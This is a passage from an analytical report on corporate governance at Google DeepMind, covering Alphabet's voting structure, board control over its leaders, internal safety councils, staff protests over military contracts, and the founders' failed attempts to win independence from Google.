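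The proposal got 31.1% of the votes at the annual meeting on 5 June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that 95.9% of the votes outside Class B supported it. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the paper assumes that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracts those 8.36 billion votes from the votes against the proposal.

This is the highest that outside support could have been. If some Class B holders abstained or backed the proposal, more of the opposition must have come from ordinary shareholders. A more cautious calculation assumes that Page and Brin voted all their shares against the proposal, and removes only those votes. The proposal still has about 79% of the remaining votes.

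The proposal would have lost even if every Class A vote had been cast for it, because Class A shares carry only 41.1% of the votes. Passing it would not by itself have changed the share structure, because it was a request to the board.

### What it would take to remove Pichai

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) classifies seven of the ten directors as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. The other three are Page, Brin and Pichai. Under Delaware's default rules, six of the independent directors could dismiss Pichai even if he and both founders voted against it. If Pichai stayed out of the vote, five of the other nine directors would be enough.

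If Alphabet's board fired Sundar Pichai, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could replace the directors responsible. Shareholders can remove directors with or without cause, and every seat comes up for election each year. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a candidate needs a majority of the voting power at the meeting, and Page and Brin control that majority by themselves. The new board could then reinstate Pichai. Directors who wanted to remove him would therefore be unwise to act before finding out what the founders thought.

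Three directors have served with the founders for two decades or more. K. Ram Shriram has been on the board since 1998, as long as Page and Brin. John Doerr joined in 1999 and Hennessy in 2004. Long service can make directors more confident in dealing with management, but Page and Brin have re-elected these three throughout that time and can vote them out at any annual meeting.

If the founders wanted Pichai out and the board refused, they could elect directors who would dismiss him. No attempt to remove him is publicly known. He also doesn't seem to need the founders' protection from other investors, since he won 98.8% of the votes for his board seat in June, and an estimated 96.3% excluding Class B shares.

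Brin can influence DeepMind without using his votes at the annual meeting. He no longer has an executive title, but Cai reports that he told hundreds of employees in April 2026 that the lab had to move faster. One source said Brin had used his implicit power as a Google co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Another said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

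The head of Google DeepMind may have to satisfy both Pichai and Brin, though only Pichai is above him on the organisation chart. Pichai would find it awkward to overrule Kavukcuoglu on something that Brin wanted.

### No guardian of a public mission

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are both meant to protect a stated mission, but nobody in the corporate chain above Google DeepMind has that job. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and its charter states its purpose as "any lawful act or activity" open to a Delaware company. Its directors may consider AI safety, but they do so as part of their duty to the company and its shareholders.

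The board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. All the members are independent directors. The committee met once in 2025. It has no published power comparable to the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a model.

In June 2026 a Canadian church pension plan proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of another board committee, Audit. Alphabet answered that its directors already had technical depth and that it had created the new risk committee. The proposal got 3.7% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts its support outside Class B at 11.5%, so it would have failed even without the founders' Class B votes. Few outside investors voted for closer supervision of AI, although most want more voting power.

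### Who reviews the models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, is the counterpart of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, unless the company adds protections. Staff test models for early signs of these abilities and write a plan for dealing with the risk when a model gets close to a level.

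Under the February 2025 version, internal councils review and approve these plans. The examples it gives are DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In April 2025 the company said Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. All three worked for Google DeepMind, whose models they were reviewing.

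The word "approve" suggests that a council can hold up a release, which would give these councils more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations Altman can reject. But the company also said the councils advise and make recommendations, and the framework has no procedure for resolving a dispute between a council and the head of the division. Management can also rewrite the framework and move its employees to other jobs. Kavukcuoglu's final say on major decisions presumably includes releases, subject to Pichai's authority.

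A council of insiders can still be useful because its members understand the models, hear about problems early and can persuade a boss who is willing to listen. It offers little protection against one who won't, and there is no public record of a council blocking a model that Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu or Pichai wanted to release.

### The weapons pledge and the staff protests

Google's staff have tried to overrule its leaders on military work, with some success at first. In 2018, after a backlash over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

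Employees have had much less success since then. In April 2024, Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government. In August, *Time* reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google replied that Nimbus was not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence, and kept the contract.

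In February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its AI principles. In a post defending the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on it. Hassabis publicly supported the change, whatever he thought in private, so it can't count as a case of Alphabet overruling him.

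The largest of these disputes began in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety there, resigned in June after months of internal lobbying, which included trying to win the support of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they left because of the deal.

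Google kept the deal. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed similar ones, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on these uses and lost the Pentagon's business. Pichai had a clear commercial reason to keep the deal despite the letter.

Some of DeepMind's London staff started a union drive in May, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which employees the union would represent. A Google spokesperson said the process was at an early stage and the company would negotiate in good faith. A recognised union could make Google bargain over working conditions, but it couldn't dismiss Kavukcuoglu or veto a contract.

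Pichai faced much less pressure than OpenAI's board did in 2023, when nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The 580 who wrote to him were a small fraction of Google's workforce, and they objected to one contract. Nolan writes that the deal went largely unnoticed by many employees. Google lost prominent researchers that summer, but the staff she interviewed mostly attributed those departures to money, poaching and frustration at falling behind.

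### Has Alphabet overruled Hassabis?

Since Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, there has been no documented case of Pichai or the board reversing a decision that Hassabis is known to have defended. Their power to overrule him has therefore not been publicly tested in that period.

Some evidence suggests Pichai gave Hassabis a lot of freedom. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters investigation that found Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue or helped it in the AI race. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If the investigation was right, a division head in a conventional hierarchy was able to resist his employer's commercial interests for years.

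That freedom had shrunk by August 2026. The day after the change of leadership, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Pichai may have imposed this on Hassabis, or Hassabis may have agreed that it made sense. Google declined to discuss the structural changes with Reuters. It told Nolan that power was not shifting to its California headquarters and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

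### Is an ordinary boss the best check?

Pichai's power over Kavukcuoglu is arguably the strongest check on the head of any of the three labs. Pichai can remove him without assembling a majority, proving misconduct or waiting for a meeting. He also controls the division's budget and its access to Google's chips, so he can restrain Kavukcuoglu to varying degrees. Dismissing Altman put OpenAI's whole business at risk, but DeepMind belongs to a company that made $132 billion in profit in 2025 and can withstand a temporary disruption at one of its divisions.

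The handover in August partly supports this view. Many DeepMind employees were upset, and Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5%, but Kavukcuoglu took over and Google carried on. But Hassabis didn't fight the decision, so nobody found out how many of his researchers would have left with him.

The objection is that a boss checks only for problems the boss cares about. The complaints about DeepMind in 2026 were that Gemini was late and weak at coding, and that the lab was too slow. Leaders of Google's cloud business expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their quarrels with DeepMind over scarce chips. Concerns about weapons and surveillance, by contrast, produced no visible change of policy. Dean, who left in August to co-found a public benefit corporation, told the *New York Times* that being outside a public company would let his team make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest,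 as Nolan reported.

Commercial motives can still favour caution. A disaster caused by Gemini could bring lawsuits and drive customers away from Google's search and cloud businesses, so Alphabet has more to lose than a start-up with one product. Pichai therefore has a reason to stop a release that would obviously embarrass the company. He has less reason to do so when the danger is uncertain or would fall mostly on other people, or when Google would soon lose customers to OpenAI or Anthropic because of the delay.

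Pichai could also remove a cautious head of DeepMind as easily as a reckless one. Many people saw Hassabis as a good steward of increasingly powerful AI, according to Axios. If his successor held back a model for six months because of worrying test results, Pichai could replace him immediately, and no trustee or nonprofit director would have the right to object. Pichai could also back the successor, but Page and Brin, whom the other shareholders can't vote out, would have to tolerate the delay.

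## DeepMind's attempts to gain independence from Google

No outsider can object when Pichai overrules or replaces the head of Google DeepMind. DeepMind's founders spent seven years trying to avoid this. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014, Google promised that an ethics board would control DeepMind's most powerful technology. After Google backed out of the board, the founders asked for a legal structure that would make DeepMind at least partly independent. Google ended those talks in April 2021.

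Most of the inside details about the talks come from one journalist, Parmy Olson. She reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that the talks had ended, and gave a fuller account in her book *Supremacy* (Lithuanian edition *Dominavimas*, 2025). The two accounts therefore don't independently confirm each other, and many of her sources are anonymous.

### The ethics board

When Facebook offered to buy DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010, proposed a board that would protect safety and ethics instead of shareholders' returns. According to Olson, Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Hassabis then told Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook could buy DeepMind only if such a board had legal control over any superintelligence DeepMind built. Zuckerberg, who had offered $800 million, refused the condition,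 and the talks collapsed.

Google accepted it after months of negotiation and paid $650 million. The founders also insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes.

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever DeepMind might create it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google.

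But the contract covered AGI, which did not exist yet. According to Hodson, the board had no control over anything DeepMind made before AGI, and neither he nor Olson explains who would have decided that AGI had arrived. The two companies had not settled who would sit on the board, though Hassabis and Suleyman expected to choose the members themselves.

The board met about a year after the sale, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Olson names ten people who attended. Three were DeepMind's founders, and three came from Google: Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and the chief lawyer, Kent Walker. The others were Musk, who had invested in DeepMind; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research; and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. If all ten had votes, the other seven could have outvoted Google's three.

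Soon afterwards Google told the founders it no longer wanted the board. It said that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk was planning to support other AI projects, and that setting up the board was legally impossible. The worry about Musk was reasonable, because he helped found OpenAI that December, but Google could have dealt with it by replacing him. The legal objection is harder to accept, because Google had signed a contract promising the board. Some of the people chosen for the board suspected Google simply didn't want to give up a profitable technology.

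Nobody has reported a second meeting. In January 2016 a *Guardian* reporter asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". According to *Deep Mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a *Guardian* article, this was the newspaper's only on-the-record answer from either company since the sale. DeepMind would not say who the members were or confirm that they had met. According to Olson, Google had already abandoned the board by then.

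Hodson wrote in 2019 that the agreement was still in force and that all three founders sat on the board. Both accounts could be right if the contract survived but the board no longer had outside members. In that case, the founders kept a claim to any future AGI, which might have protected them from Google, but no outsider had a say over what Hassabis did with it.

### Plans for a separate company

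Google offered the founders more autonomy in place of the board, and the plan changed several times over the next six years:

| Period | Plan | Who would have governed DeepMind | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2015 | An autonomous unit of the new group, Alphabet | A board of its own | Its own budget, possibly with outside investors | Google created Alphabet but gave DeepMind no new legal independence |
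| From about 2016 | An "Alphabet company" with separate profit-and-loss accounts | Alphabet, as owner | DeepMind would get half of what its improvements to Google's products earned | Google withdrew the offer |
| By May 2017 | A "global interest company", partly owned by Alphabet | A nine-member operating board, and six trustees to protect the mission | $15 billion from Google over ten years | The planned separation in September 2017 never happened |
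| Until April 2021 | A partial spin-out or a nonprofit-style structure | No board publicly reported | No sum publicly reported | Google ended the talks |

The dates are the weakest part of Olson's account. Google announced Alphabet in August 2015, about 18 months after buying DeepMind, but she puts the ethics board's meeting about a year after the sale and describes a year and a half of talks about autonomy before the announcement. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on Hassabis also places the $15 billion later than she does.

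The global interest company was the most ambitious plan. DeepMind would have given Alphabet an exclusive licence to use its inventions to improve Google's search business, but spent most of its money and research effort on problems such as drug discovery, health care and climate change. The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to work out the details.

The operating board would have decided by majority vote. Its members were to be the three founders, three people from Alphabet (Page, Pichai and Sergey Brin) and three independent directors. If the founders and Alphabet's three each voted as a bloc, either side would have needed two of the independent directors to win.

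That would have checked both sides. Alphabet could not have imposed a decision on DeepMind without outside support, and Hassabis could not have ignored Alphabet with only his co-founders' support. If the board had also had the usual power to choose the chief executive, Alphabet's three members and two independent members could have dismissed him.

The six trustees were to make sure DeepMind kept to its social and ethical mission, and DeepMind would have published their names and decisions. The founders invited former US president Barack Obama, as well as a former vice-president and a former CIA director.

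Olson does not name the vice-president or the CIA director, but one of her sources said that several of the people the founders approached had accepted. She does not mention the trustees having any power to dismiss anyone or stop a project.

The $15 billion was in a letter of intent, which is not legally binding. Hassabis often told colleagues with satisfaction that Pichai had signed it. The funding would have come to $1.5 billion a year, roughly four times the £282 million that Hodson says DeepMind lost in 2017. But Google was to provide the money, so DeepMind would still have depended on Google financially for its first decade of independence.

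In May 2017 Hassabis and Suleyman took more than 300 employees to a retreat in Scotland, presented the plan and said the separation would be complete by September. They asked everyone to keep it secret.

### Why Google refused

It became harder for DeepMind to leave Google as DeepMind became more successful. In March 2016 its AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, at the board game Go, and Google then used AlphaGo to promote its technology in China. Google withdrew the offer to make DeepMind an Alphabet company because AI, and DeepMind with it, had become more important than ever to Google's business.

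The founders also had less support from Google's leadership. Page had long dreamed of building powerful AI and had agreed to the ethics board, but in 2015 he stepped back from running Google and Pichai took over as its chief executive. Olson thinks Pichai didn't have the time, and probably didn't have much desire, to help one of Google's most valuable units break away.

Hassabis had some bargaining power. Many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, and Hodson argued that Google would rather have them working for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But the founders are not known to have threatened a mass departure. They also had money tied up in the sale, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed their final payments by two years. OpenAI's staff were in a stronger position in 2023, when Microsoft was ready to hire them all.

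The talks ended in late April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports the founders' argument that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. It also reports that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn something from its research. Google had a fair case as an owner, since it had bought the whole company, paid for years of research and owed its shareholders a return. But Google could have foreseen all of this in 2014, when it agreed to the ethics board.

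Google did leave DeepMind with a kind of ethics board. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised the *Journal*'s report that a board mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Three of the ten people at the 2015 meeting had been Google executives.

Alphabet overruled Hassabis when it refused DeepMind the independence he had wanted for years. Its power over DeepMind's chief executive has therefore been tested, although the dispute was about DeepMind's legal structure and not the safety of a particular model.

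### The panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work

When Suleyman started DeepMind Health in 2016, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to examine the division's work. The division was developing Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, and needed confidential hospital records.

One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for real oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise DeepMind openly.

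Huppert had a point, since public criticism can embarrass a company that depends on patients' trust. But the panel could not stop Google from taking over the work. In 2016, Suleyman had promised that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, five days after reports that Google had created its own health division, DeepMind Health announced that it would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

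The hospitals had more power than the panel. DeepMind said that a hospital's contract would move to Google only if the hospital consented.

Google disbanded the panel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Slashdot picked up in April 2019 in *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. Earlier that month, Google had also cancelled a separate council of outsiders meant to advise the whole company on AI ethics. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the council had lasted barely more than a week, and that Google cancelled it after a controversy over several of its members. It was supposed to have eight members and meet four times that year.

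### Suleyman's departure

Suleyman lost his position soon afterwards. He ran DeepMind's applied division, which looked for practical uses of its research in areas such as health and energy. In August 2019, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that he was on leave after controversy over some of the projects he had led. That December he announced that he was moving to Google to work on policy.

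Being a co-founder had not guaranteed him a place in DeepMind's leadership. He is not known to have fought the move to Google, so his case is weak evidence about what would happen to a leader who refused to go. With his move, DeepMind lost the ethics board's strongest advocate more than a year before Google ended the talks on independence.

### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pichai announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind in AI.

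Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. He gained authority over researchers from a rival group and over the models that Google needed most. In return, he had to answer much more directly for Google's commercial progress. Olson argues that in DeepMind's early years, Google Brain's work on improving Google's advertising had left DeepMind freer to pursue AGI. After the merger, there was no separate Brain team to do that work.

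DeepMind kept its name, its London base and a chief executive of its own, at least until August 2026. When Hassabis gave up that post, Google said that he and much of the division's leadership would stay in London. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that some employees described a "background pressure" to move work to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and saw the change of leadership as part of it.

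The merger also made the 2014 ban on military use harder to apply. Gemini came from the combined unit, so Google could argue that it was not simply DeepMind's technology. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon a "cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that such deals would not happen. He is not publicly known to have tried to enforce that condition.

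### Independence outside Google

Alphabet has been more willing to support separate companies when it does not have to give up its main AI models. Hassabis still runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet spun off. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google will also invest in and provide cloud computing to Discovery Loop, the public benefit corporation that Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean is starting with three colleagues. Dean's group left Google to start its company, whereas DeepMind's founders had wanted to take their whole laboratory with them.

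By 2026 Hassabis was looking to the US government for an outside check. He proposed that it include a Frontier AI Standards Body, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Google could not cancel such a body the way it cancelled the ethics board. The body would govern every company that produces a frontier model, so Google's competitors would have to follow the same rules.
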